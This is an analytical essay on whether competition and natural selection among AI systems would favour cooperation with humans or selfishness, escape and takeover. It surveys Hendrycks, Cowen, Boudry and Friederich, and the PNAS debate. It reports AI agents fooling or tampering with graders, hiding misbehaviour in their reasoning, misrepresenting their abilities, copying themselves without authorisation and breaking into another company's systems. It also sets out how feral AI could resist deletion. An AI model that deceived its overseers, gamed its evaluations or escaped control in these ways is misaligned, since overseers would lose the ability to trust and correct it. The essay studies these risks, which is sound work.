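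This happens because everyone in a group shares the same fund and risk, so whoever gives less finishes ahead. A player can rise in the ranking while making everyone poorer, itself included. In a larger population, it also has to compete with players in groups that did better. A world run by five or six very powerful AI systems would be more like the single group. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues, in which selection between individuals led to defection but selection between groups preserved helpful behaviour. That fits Millidge's account of human evolution, but selection between groups requires many groups, some of which lose.

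Enforcement can replace personal retaliation. In *CoopEval* (2026), which tested mechanisms that support cooperation, such as contracts, evolutionary pressure led to cooperative outcomes 90% to 100% of the time. By contrast, in the preliminary results of *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over the population by the second round of evolution when the punishments had no explicit values. Cooperation also did well in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of prehistoric hunter-gatherers, where the agents that survived most reliably had a morality that covered everyone or was based on returning favours.

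These experiments mostly support Millidge's conditions. Cooperation tends to spread where agents can remember and punish, and to collapse in large anonymous groups. The experiments give less support to the idea that competition creates good values, because the models already had habits from training. Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested kept contributing even when there was no risk of catastrophe and they could only lose by contributing.

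Those habits also change quickly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% across 25 models, with no evolution involved. Over four generations of OpenAI's models the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The companies' training choices may therefore matter more than later selection.

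Selection can also change traits that nobody meant to select. Pilgrim and colleagues had twenty copies of one model answer arithmetic questions, each with slightly different standing instructions. New agents with altered versions of a successful agent's instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When it charged for output length instead, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. With no selection, accuracy rose to 67%, which could be due to chance. The agents never interacted, so the experiment did not test cooperation. But concern for humans could similarly rise or fall as a side effect of market selection for some other trait.

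The evidence also has a large gap. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pot game and the catastrophe game, all the players have the same moves and the same stakes. None of them is in the position humans would be in, slower and weaker than the others and perhaps with little to offer them.

### Cooperation with whom?

Readers of the talk pressed Millidge on this point. One could imagine an economy of machines with trust, reputation, alliances and even affection, but saw no reason to be confident that any of it would extend to humans. The reader pointed out that corporations already have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world of only corporations would be dead.

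Millidge mostly agreed. He replied that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but not always or systematically. He still thinks cooperation may be a common outcome, but conceded that it "doesn't have to involve humans". Another reader added that humans became good to other humans of similar power, and that their treatment of other species is not encouraging.

The survival of human-like values is therefore a separate matter from the survival of humans. Wolves are loyal and affectionate within the pack but still kill elk. A species can also thrive without sharing the values of those in power, as wheat does because humans have a use for it. Someone who mainly wants kindness and curiosity to exist in the future might take some comfort from a world of kind machines without people, but humanity would still have died out.

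Even cooperation that does include humans might not last. One reader distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from being friendly because it is useful. People drop merely useful habits all the time, as when a child stops asking its parents for lifts once it no longer needs them. If an AI treats people well only out of a useful habit, it will stop when the habit is no longer useful, and it does not need to be superintelligent to notice that this has happened.

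Millidge advises aligning as many AI systems as possible, so that they can band together against the few that turn out badly. Their values can differ as long as they overlap in ways that are decent for humans. He also wants to connect human brains directly to AI systems, so that people can take part in their society. This advice is much more modest than the claim that a balance among AI systems could replace alignment.

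### Humans as part of the cooperating group

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has also looked for a way to bring humans inside. In an online dialogue with plex, a pseudonymous AI safety researcher, Tang discusses symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms join to form a new one. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy, for example, descend from bacteria that a larger cell took in. Tang suggests that a union like this might be more stable than a partnership between separate organisms, which over time ends with one of them taking over. The mitochondrion would keep some agency, and the larger cell would represent it.

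Elsewhere Tang borrows the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that wheat domesticated farmers while farmers were domesticating wheat. If so, a slower community can shape a faster one. Tang proposes many local AI systems, called *kami* after the spirits of Japanese tradition, each tied to one web of relationships. Tang adds that such a system should step back when people need it less, as one did when her father's health improved.

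plex doubts that people would matter inside such a union. Human input would be "an unnecessary appendage", and AI systems that ignored it would beat those that didn't. The biology favours plex here. Mitochondria have lost most of their original genes, many of them to the cell's nucleus, and they can no longer live on their own. They have survived in vast numbers with hardly any influence.

Tang then brought up Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which very capable AI Minds run spaceships and enjoy having humans aboard. plex replied that the Culture works because its Minds share the same values and would unite to stop any Mind that did something repulsive, which makes them a kind of singleton. plex argued that if the Minds were competing for power, a rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans would only get those humans the barest quarters that satisfied it. Tang accepted that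 a community that looks after its members can still lose to a rival that devotes everything to conquest, if nobody can punish the rival.

They disagreed more about whether AI systems can stay limited in scope, as the *kami* would have to. Tang hoped that limited, steerable systems would earn better returns, so that building unlimited ones would come to seem as irresponsible as making Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. plex expected unlimited systems to earn far more, and said that Freon was easy to give up because good replacements existed. Tang answered that the replacements were not ready when countries agreed to phase Freon out, and that the deadline forced companies to develop them. But in that case, competition between companies supported the limit only after governments had agreed on it in a treaty.

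## The view that natural selection favours AI systems that disregard humans

Evolutionary theory can also support a much darker forecast than Millidge's. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the AI systems with the most influence will probably be ones that spread at people's expense. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper for a wide audience, in words rather than equations. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

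1. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Competition between companies and between armed forces makes this selection strong, perhaps strong enough to override what designers intend.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish traits, and the circumstances in which it favours altruism mostly don't hold between AI systems and humans.
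4. Therefore the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish towards humans.

The first premise, which applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, is the least likely to be wrong. Customers want different things from AI, so developers build different systems. Developers reuse designs and data even when they train a new model from scratch, and they copy products that sell well.

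The weakest part of this premise is the assumption that AI systems will resemble their predecessors, because an AI that designs its own successor may produce something quite unlike itself. Harris (2026) models this case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* and finds that reproductive success need not rise over the generations and could fall to zero. It does rise to the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every system has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of making a "locked" copy, which produces only further copies of itself.

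For the second premise, Hendrycks imagines leaders at war who expect certain defeat if the enemy lets AI run its weapons and they don't. They might let AI run their own weapons too, even with a 10% chance of losing control of them. He also points to the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions are much harder to follow. Developers gave up transparency because opaque systems performed better. This is decent evidence that competition can remove a property people value, but it isn't evidence that competition removes concern for humans, because no chess program ever had that concern.

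### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps to spread an individual's own information, such as an animal's genes or an AI's code and design, often at the expense of others. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) divides selfishness into egoism and nepotism, so an AI that is generous to similar AI systems but not to people still counts as selfish.

Selfishness in this sense does not require malice or consciousness. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mother then becomes ready to mate sooner. The lions are not trying to spread their genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself and die out. Similarly, an AI could be selfish towards people without knowing what a person is. One of Hendrycks's examples is an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody without a job.

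That example shows how broad the definition is. By the same standard, tractors were selfish towards the farm labourers they replaced, yet humanity survived their introduction. So even if selfish AI systems prevail, human extinction does not necessarily follow. AI agents may pose an extra danger because they could act in the world by themselves and might eventually have no need of us. Hendrycks notes that car designs also evolve but are not agents, and that political parties evolve but cannot exist without people.

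### Two agents that differ in one rule

Hendrycks illustrates the process with companies that give AI agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with limits on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The two agents behave alike nearly all the time, but the second breaks the law on the rare occasions when doing so is profitable and would go unnoticed. It therefore earns slightly more, and other companies copy it.

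A small advantage is enough for the second agent to become dominant. Suppose it spreads 2% faster in each round of copying and starts as 1% of all agents. After 100 rounds it makes up about 7% of them, after 300 rounds 79%, and after 500 more than 99%. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters, not the number of years. With one round a month, 300 rounds take 25 years. With one round an hour, they would take less than two weeks. Selection can't go that fast here, because although a company can copy an agent in seconds, it may need months to learn which agent made more money.

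If the authorities catch enough of the second agent's crimes that fines cost it more than it gains from them, the law-abiding agent spreads instead. Which agent selection favours therefore depends on enforcement, and on whether people are still able to enforce the law.

In Hendrycks's story, people gradually lose the ability to decide which agents get copied. After an agent has gone months without a mistake, a company stops checking its work, because checking is slow. The company then gives the agent access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Agents that have become part of a power grid or a financial system are hard to switch off, so they last longer than agents that people can easily replace. Eventually AI systems design the next AI systems. Each step makes sense for the company that takes it, since a company that refuses falls behind.

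### Routes to altruism

Biologists know of several ways natural selection can favour helping others. Hendrycks reviews them and concludes that most would lead AI systems to help each other but would do little for humans.

The most familiar mechanism for cooperation is direct reciprocity, in which one party helps another and expects a favour back. Hendrycks thinks this would protect humans only as long as they can do something for AI systems. People often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, which can do little for them. A favour is worth no more to an AI than the resources it would need to do the job itself. Suppose an AI uses 1 unit of resources to help a person, who then does a job that would have taken the AI 3 units. The AI gains 2 units. If it improves until it could do that job with 0.1 units, it would lose 0.9 units from the same exchange.

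In indirect reciprocity, others help those with a reputation for being helpful. An AI might therefore treat people well to impress other AI systems. Hendrycks expects AI systems to build reputations among themselves and leave humans out. Whether he is right depends largely on whether AI systems would take cruelty to humans as a sign of how an AI would treat other AIs. Among people, harming animals only sometimes damages a reputation. People distrust a neighbour who tortures cats, but they do business with a farmer who sends pigs to slaughter.

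Kin selection favours helping relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, it does so when relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one-half, so a gene for helping siblings spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. An AI's relatedness to a human is about zero, so no benefit to the human is large enough to meet the condition. Two copies of the same AI have a relatedness close to one, so selection favours helping a copy even if it gains only slightly more than the helper loses. Kin selection would therefore make AI systems favour their own kind. Hendrycks adds that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would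 not like AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

Group selection could help if groups whose members sacrifice for one another outcompete other groups, as Darwin suggested of human tribes. But to protect people, groups of humans and AI systems would have to outcompete groups of AI systems alone, and Hendrycks expects the AI-only groups to win once humans add nothing. Competition between groups can also make them vicious towards outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop but attack other troops without mercy.

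Hendrycks argues that very intelligent AI systems' ability to reason about morality would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the systems choose to act on them. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold would be about one in three. Even a sincerely moral AI might be dangerous. If it concluded that it should maximise the total pleasure in the world, it could decide to replace people with machines that produce more pleasure from the same energy.

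Hendrycks has more hope for well-designed training incentives, for an artificial conscience that blocks an AI's harmful actions from within, and for institutions, including a coalition of AI systems that restrains the others. He thinks all of these have flaws and recommends using many at once.

His case against the natural routes is convincing for a world in which humans have nothing to offer and no influence over what spreads, but less so for the years before that, while people still own the computers and pay for the electricity.

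### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen focused on those early years in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He could not see why Hendrycks, who by Cowen's account puts the chance of doom above 80%, was so convinced by what Cowen considered a series of verbal arguments. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, so Cowen asked for one that included two simple ideas.

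Cowen argues that people will, at least at first, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubts that most of us want ruthless assistants, since we don't all look for ruthless employees. He also argues that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results when the employer cannot observe its effort. If AI systems don't mind risk, Cowen suggests, such contracts might get ideal work out of them. If they do mind risk, they will do less than they should, but often still a fair amount. If they do nothing useful, people may stop investing in them, so they won't spread.

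Hendrycks partly anticipates the first idea. He counts most human choices about AI as part of natural selection, because a company under pressure selects whatever keeps it competitive. He also warns that a system can spread by merely *appearing* useful. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), a shorter article by Hendrycks, gives the example of social media algorithms that choose what people see. Platforms keep the algorithms that hold attention longest, and platforms that refuse to use addictive methods lose out. The algorithms harm many people even though people select them.

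Researchers have since built models of the kind Cowen wanted. Harris assumes, as Cowen does, that humans decide how much computing power each AI gets for its successors. If an AI's success is the sum of its real ability and its skill at deceiving human judges, evolution increases both. For example, a system with 7 points of ability and 3 of deception beats an honest system with 9 points of ability, though people would be better off with the honest one. Harris suggests judging AI systems by objective tests instead of human opinion. That could work for mathematics, but nobody has an objective test of whether an AI cares about people.

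Developers already see this kind of problem in training and testing. Lo and Zhao describe researchers penalising AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and carried on with it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

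Lo and Zhao's own model is closer to what Cowen had in mind, because human rewards can make helpfulness advantageous to an AI. An AI gives up a share *c* of its resources to help humans. Humans try to reward the helpful systems with extra resources *B*, but they get it right only with probability *s*. The difference between a helpful system's chance of getting the reward and an unhelpful one's is therefore *r* = 2*s* − 1. Selection favours full helpfulness if *rB* is at least *c*. This is Hamilton's rule again, with the accuracy of the reward in place of relatedness, so humans do not have to be an AI's relatives to benefit.

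Suppose helping uses 10% of an AI's resources and the reward is worth 20% of them. If people identify helpful systems 90% of the time, *r* is 0.8 and the reward gives helpful systems an average advantage of 16%, which is more than the 10% they use. If people are right only 70% of the time, *r* is 0.4 and the advantage is 8%, which is less than they use.

Some helpfulness can survive even then as insurance against failures that may hit every copy of a model at once, because people may prefer to restore the models that have helped them. But an AI that can recover by itself needs this insurance less. If such failures occur in 2% of training cycles, helping reduces growth by 10%, and people offer no reward except restoration, selection stops favouring any helpfulness once AI systems can restore about a fifth as much as humans can, however accurately people choose.

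Cowen was right that human choices can change the outcome, and the paper is weaker for not modelling them properly. But his reply holds only while people can tell good systems from bad ones and have something the systems need. He says that both of his ideas apply early on. Contracts have the same limit, since an employer must be able to pay and somebody must be able to enforce the terms. Boudry and Friederich develop a related reply in *The Selfish Machine*, comparing AI to a domesticated species.

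### Selfish behaviour and selfish motives

In response to Hendrycks's EA Forum summary of the paper, *AI and Evolution* (Dan H, 2023), a reader who signs as EJT argued that the paper conflates two kinds of altruism. Behaviour is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it helps others to spread while reducing one's own spread, and altruistic in its motive if it comes from concern for others. Loving parents care about their children for the children's own sake, but raising them also spreads the parents' genes. A babysitter who works long hours purely for money, and has fewer children as a result, has a selfish motive but helps somebody else's genes to spread.

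EJT reads Hendrycks as arguing that selection favours AI systems that are selfish in the evolutionary sense, that such systems will also lack real concern for people, and that selection therefore favours uncaring systems. But being selfish in this sense does not imply lacking concern for people. If people copy the AI systems that seem to care about them and switch off the others, real concern for people helps an AI to spread. Hendrycks explains that "selfish" does not refer to intent, but early in the paper he writes that selfish AI systems "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans".

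An uncaring AI could pretend to care. EJT answers that this takes patience, skill at deception and an understanding of its own situation, so people might weed out uncaring systems before they develop these traits. That hope was more reasonable in 2023 than it is now, because AI agents already put a lot of effort into fooling the systems that grade them.

An uncaring AI might also have more options, such as breaking the law when nobody is looking. EJT points out that a caring AI can break rules too, when that best helps people. It could even devote all its resources to copying itself while the competition lasts, and start looking after people once the competition has eased. But people would have to survive until then, and in the meantime the caring AI would treat them much as an uncaring one does.

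EJT's distinction shows that selection need not produce malice, or even indifference, but not that people would be safe. Parental love has lasted because children always carry their parents' genes, whereas concern for humans helps an AI to spread only while humans influence what gets copied. After that, any resources the AI devotes to people slow its spread. Motives can persist after they stop aiding reproduction, as when people lovingly raise adopted children, but selection would then work against concern for humans.

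### Groups that can read each other's code

EJT also thinks Hendrycks underrates group selection. The usual difficulty is keeping selfish individuals out of altruistic groups. Selfish animals can get in by faking altruism, or a mutation can make the offspring of altruistic parents selfish.

EJT expects both to be rarer among AI systems. If AI systems can read each other's code, they can spot one that is faking altruism. And an AI that wants its aims to succeed has reason to ensure that any AI it creates shares them. Altruistic AI systems could therefore form groups that exclude cheats and would probably outcompete groups of selfish ones.

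This is a good answer to the claim that competition must make AI systems selfish towards *each other*. At present, though, reading the code would not be enough, because a modern AI consists mostly of billions of numbers set by training, and even its developers cannot reliably work out its intentions from them. Future AI systems may be much better at this. Hendrycks adds that evolution can favour self-deception, and an AI that sincerely believed its own dangerous plan to be harmless would pass an inspection of its beliefs.

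Millidge concedes that cooperation need not involve humans, and this holds even if AI systems can inspect each other perfectly. Humans cannot offer their minds for such inspection, and if they had little to contribute, they would look rather like the free-riders that the group wants to exclude. A group that also checked its members for kindness to humans would take on a burden that a group checking only for loyalty avoids.

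### Competition as the source of the danger

If Hendrycks is right, rivalry makes AI systems dangerous, so it doesn't protect humanity. A balance of power can stop any one system from taking over while selection continues among all of them. In the example of the two marketing agents, no agent ever grows strong enough to threaten the rest, but almost all of them end up willing to break the law.

Hendrycks's own optimistic story therefore involves very little competition. In it, a single trustworthy company discovers how to build human-level AI, makes sure it is safe, and sells it so cheaply that others have little reason to develop their own. He considers this highly improbable. He recommends that companies and countries cooperate to remove the competitive pressure, whereas Brin wants to set AI systems against each other and reward the winners.

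The variety that Brin values could make matters worse. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that populations adapt faster when their members vary more. Harris derives a version for members that copy themselves exactly, in which average reproductive success rises each generation by its variance divided by its mean. Suppose half of all AI systems leave 1 copy each and half leave 1.2. The average is 1.1, and it rises by about 0.009 in the next generation. If half leave 0.8 copies and half leave 1.4, the average is still 1.1, but it rises by about 0.082, nine times as much.

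The speed of selection depends on how much AI systems vary in success, so systems with very different designs would not speed it up if they all spread at the same rate. Brin's rule that AI systems should be roughly equal in strength would therefore slow selection if somebody enforced it. Enforcing it would mean repeatedly taking resources from the fastest-growing systems, which are the most able to resist.

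## The view that selection will stay in human hands

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI development is more like dog breeding than like evolution in the wild. Hendrycks counts a company's choice between AI systems as natural selection, and Boudry and Friederich agree that such choices meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet it has mostly made dogs gentler. People kill a dog that attacks them, or at least stop it from having puppies, so aggression towards humans is a severe disadvantage.

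If this view is right, AI systems could compete for a long time without turning on people, because people would keep choosing the obedient ones. This hope doesn't require AI systems to restrain each other, but Boudry has since added that if some AI escaped human control, he expects the systems still under control to keep it in check.

### Domesticated and feral AI

Evolution can be more or less Darwinian. To compare cases, Boudry and Friederich use what the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls a Darwinian space. Each dimension is a feature that a population can have to varying degrees, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents, or how much an individual's success depends on its own qualities rather than luck. Populations in one corner have all the features that let natural selection build complex adaptations out of many small changes. Populations further from that corner lack some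 of these features. Empires, for example, grow at each other's expense but don't have offspring, and most computer viruses multiply without mutating.

AI development also differs from blind natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so an AI can inherit from many sources at once, while an animal has only one or two parents. Engineers also replace whole designs in a single step. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent agents with some foresight do the selecting. They say Hendrycks shows that AI will evolve in a broad sense that includes breeding, but then predicts selfishness, which comes from blind selection.

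Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. By this test, AI is domesticated as long as people decide which systems to develop, copy and withdraw. GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition with other models in the wild. Feral AI would copy itself without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich accept that this could be gravely dangerous, because many generations of such competition might well produce systems that resist any attempt to switch them off.

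Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, because the people who control its reproduction could select for harmful traits. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

In a plain-language account of the paper he wrote with fellow philosopher Friederich, Boudry recalls that Friederich was initially much more worried about AI than he was. Afterwards, Friederich worried less about evolutionary scenarios, though still about other routes to disaster, while Boudry took evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

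### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Both kinds of selection already exist inside computers. The biologist Tom Ray wrote the program Tierra in 1990. According to *The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, he got the idea years earlier, when a stranger in a cafeteria mentioned that a program could copy itself and Ray thought of adding mutation.

In Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no one defines success for them. According to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, parasites evolved that skipped the computationally demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from nearby programs. Their hosts became resistant, and then hyperparasites appeared. Cooperative programs also evolved, but cheats invaded them. Tierra's creator, Thomas Ray, could have switched off the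 sealed environment in which this happened, so the programs were outside human control only in the sense that no one chose which of them survived.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, breeds AI agents that write software. It takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on two sets of programming problems. Agents that do well produce more new versions. The agents get better at coding, including at changing their own code. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* still counts the process as domesticated, because people chose the problems.

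| | Where new variants come from | What decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Mating and random mutation | Breeders |
| Tierra | Random changes | Competition for memory and processing time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model rewrites the code | Scores on tests that people chose |
| AI that designs its own successors, without human control | The AI's designs | The AI's own criteria |

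Boudry and Friederich expect a very capable AI to plan its own evolution, and see no reason for it to submit to trial and error. They suggest that blind selection will matter less as intelligence grows. This is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks, but an AI that designs its own successors is not domesticated either, and humans would no longer control selection. Whether people survived would depend on that AI's goals, so humanity would still need to have solved alignment.

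People might also have little time to react. A companion paper by Lo and Zhao, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares evolution by inherited differences alone, evolution in which offspring also inherit what their parents learned, and evolution that the agents themselves direct. When learning works well enough, adaptation is slowest in the first and fastest in the third.

### The exchange in PNAS

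On 20 April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in the journal PNAS. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI is almost the same. The two groups disagree about how long people can keep control of selection.

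Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that breeding AI could weaken people's control over it. Developers breed AI for intelligence, and superior intelligence is a large part of how people control other species. Breeding cows for more milk does not make them better at escaping. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, says that millennia of breeding made animals easier to control, whereas breeding AI for intelligence would make it better at deceiving people and escaping. The three researchers therefore want people to keep complete, central control over AI reproduction.

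Boudry had answered at length by May in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), and PNAS published a condensed version of his arguments in July. He denies that intelligence brings a wish to escape. He points out that people have bred chess programs for decades, and that the programs are now far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. He thinks a drive for dominance has to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

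The chess example shows that a system can be skilled without seeking power. It does less to answer the worry about ability, because a chess program improves only at chess, not at predicting the people who could switch it off. An AI that gets better at planning, programming and predicting people also gets better at escaping, whether or not that is its aim. If breeders produce millions of such systems, even a few with the wrong aims would be a problem.

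A clever AI might also work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. That reply is hasty, because selection always works on variants that already exist. Their better reply is that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and breeding against it, though this holds only if the designers are able to detect it.

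In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) doubt that humans can keep control of selection. Breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour tend to miss rare failures. If an AI does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. Customers who then use it for ten million tasks can expect about a hundred failures. Müller and colleagues add that the most useful systems tend to be harder to control, and that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting or authorisation, though not as a result of evolution.

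Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* grants the point about behaviour but says it applied to all breeding until recently, since people bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes. This is true, but breeders sometimes got nasty surprises. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. A poisonous potato harms the people who eat it before anyone stops growing it, so breeders can learn from such mistakes only when the mistakes are small enough to survive.

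The two sides also disagree about caution. Müller and colleagues want governments to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, without waiting for certainty. Boudry replies that caution can harm people too, and blames exaggerated fear of nuclear energy for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Yet he allows that irreversible catastrophes may be a special case, and he agrees with Müller and colleagues on the most urgent rule, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

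A rule like this needs a way to tell when a system is becoming evolvable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, published on 10 July, propose that assessors check for five things:

- the system can start new copies of itself;
- its instructions, memories, tools or code carry over from one version to the next;
- something produces variation, such as retraining or self-modification;
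- some versions do better than others, for instance because they earn more or avoid detection;
- the system can act on the outside world, through a web browser or rented computers for example.

Under this proposal, developers of powerful agents would keep records of each system's ancestry, much as breeders keep pedigrees. Agents could not rent computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke every variant. The safety question then becomes "Can this system become a lineage?" The proposal is more practical than a general demand for control, but it contains no numerical limits, and a developer cannot revoke a model that strangers have already downloaded.

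### What people select for

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download, copy and alter it. As these models spread in 2026, control over AI reproduction became more scattered. According to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's April paper, such a world looks less like husbandry and more like ecology. Boudry answers that scattered control is normal in breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers each saved the seeds they liked, without any central plan. He adds that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type, just as dog lineages diverged.

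Buyers' different tastes preserve variety among AI systems, but tastes they share, such as a preference for low cost, can reduce it. In the arithmetic experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, one market charged agents for the length of their output, and the winning instructions there included "Silence is mandatory". Descendants of a single founding agent made up an average of 93% of that market's final population, and in eight of the ten runs they had replaced all the others. Without selection, the leading line averaged 32%.

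The researchers controlled every rule in that experiment, so the agents were fully domesticated, yet their accuracy still collapsed as their answers became much shorter. Pilgrim and colleagues expect that many other traits are linked in ways that are harder to foresee. They cite an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code also made it misbehave well beyond coding.

Some people who select AIs will have bad intentions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that even if an AI company selects for docility, platforms may later select for addictiveness and attackers for offensive power. Boudry calls this human wrongdoing, comparable to the tobacco industry's, and says that blind evolution has nothing to do with it. He is right about the cause, but it makes little difference to the people at risk whether evolution or human wrongdoing made an AI dangerous.

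Boudry and Friederich argue that competition can reward safety, citing aviation and nuclear power, which both became much safer over the decades. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, helped to bankrupt Pan Am. But passengers want safe planes because they will be on board, whereas the buyer of an AI may profit from a system that harms only other people. Boudry himself attributes much of the improvement in nuclear safety to public fear of radiation, so nuclear power is better evidence for strict regulation than for markets. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, and that its makers understand its inner workings far less well.

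Boudry cites an argument by Will Rinehart that AI companies are competing to improve alignment. Newer models have scored higher on alignment tests, and pressure to release them has given companies a reason to build better tools for aligning them. This is good evidence that customers and companies dislike misbehaviour they can see, but much weaker evidence about misbehaviour they can't see, because a model can also raise its score by hiding what the tests look for. Some models did this when researchers penalised them for what they wrote in their reasoning.

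In other experiments, competition rewarded bad behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues describe one by Ying and colleagues (2026), in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. In another, by El and Zou (2025), agents trained to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also behaved more harmfully. In both experiments, the judges could reward only what the agents showed them.

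Controlling whether AI systems reproduce also doesn't mean controlling how they behave. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of the OpenAI agents in the evaluation where many tried to fool their grader also helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. These agents were domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, because people had created them and chosen to run them.

Finally, people may not bother to select AI systems carefully. Finding out which systems behave well takes effort, but everybody benefits from the result. In Lo and Zhao's model, if those benefits are shared equally, people who leave the checking to others do better, and careful checking dies out. If checkers get some private benefit, checking can last, but only if enough people already do it. Once checking starts to decline, AI systems have less reason to be helpful, and people then have even less reason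 to check.

### If some AI went feral

Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose. He agrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that people would then find it very hard to eliminate, because each attempt favours the copies best able to survive it.

Resistance to deletion can spread quickly. Suppose each sweep deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half the copies of a resistant variant, and the survivors multiply until the population returns to its original size before the next sweep. If the variant starts as one copy in a million, it makes up about 11% of the population after three sweeps and 86% after four.

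Even so, Boudry does not expect feral AI to end humanity. He predicts an arms race in which attackers and defenders keep adapting and neither side wins for good, with security experts using domesticated AI to hunt feral AI. His closest comparison is computer viruses. A new virus may have an advantage for a while, but defenders catch up long before it reaches every computer, and decades of this contest have not produced a true catastrophe. He also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. He thinks feral AI threatens human existence only if one system improves itself so fast that it wins before anyone can respond, which he considers very implausible.

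This is a version of the suggestion that a balance among AI systems would keep people alive. Whether defenders would keep up depends partly on the balance between cyber attack and defence. The record with malware is weak evidence that they would, because most computer viruses don't mutate, as Boudry and Friederich themselves note. The decades without catastrophe were mostly a contest between human programmers, many of whom wanted their victims' computers to keep working. We can infer little from them about a contest with software that evolves by itself.

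The comparison with parasites depends on a parasite's need for a living host. An infection that spreads to two new people a day and lets each victim live for ten days infects twenty people per victim. A harsher strain that spreads to four people a day but kills in three days infects only twelve, so the milder strain does better. But if the harsher strain could go on spreading after its victim died, killing the victim would not reduce its spread. Feral AI would need computers and electricity, but it would need living people only as long as people kept these running.

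Lo and Zhao find the same dependence in their model. When AI systems cannot recover from failures without human help, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI population, which reduces the harm it does to people. Under their assumptions, this prevents AI from driving humans to zero. The protection disappears when AI can sustain its own growth. A decline in human numbers can then make AI less helpful, which speeds up the decline, potentially until no humans are left.

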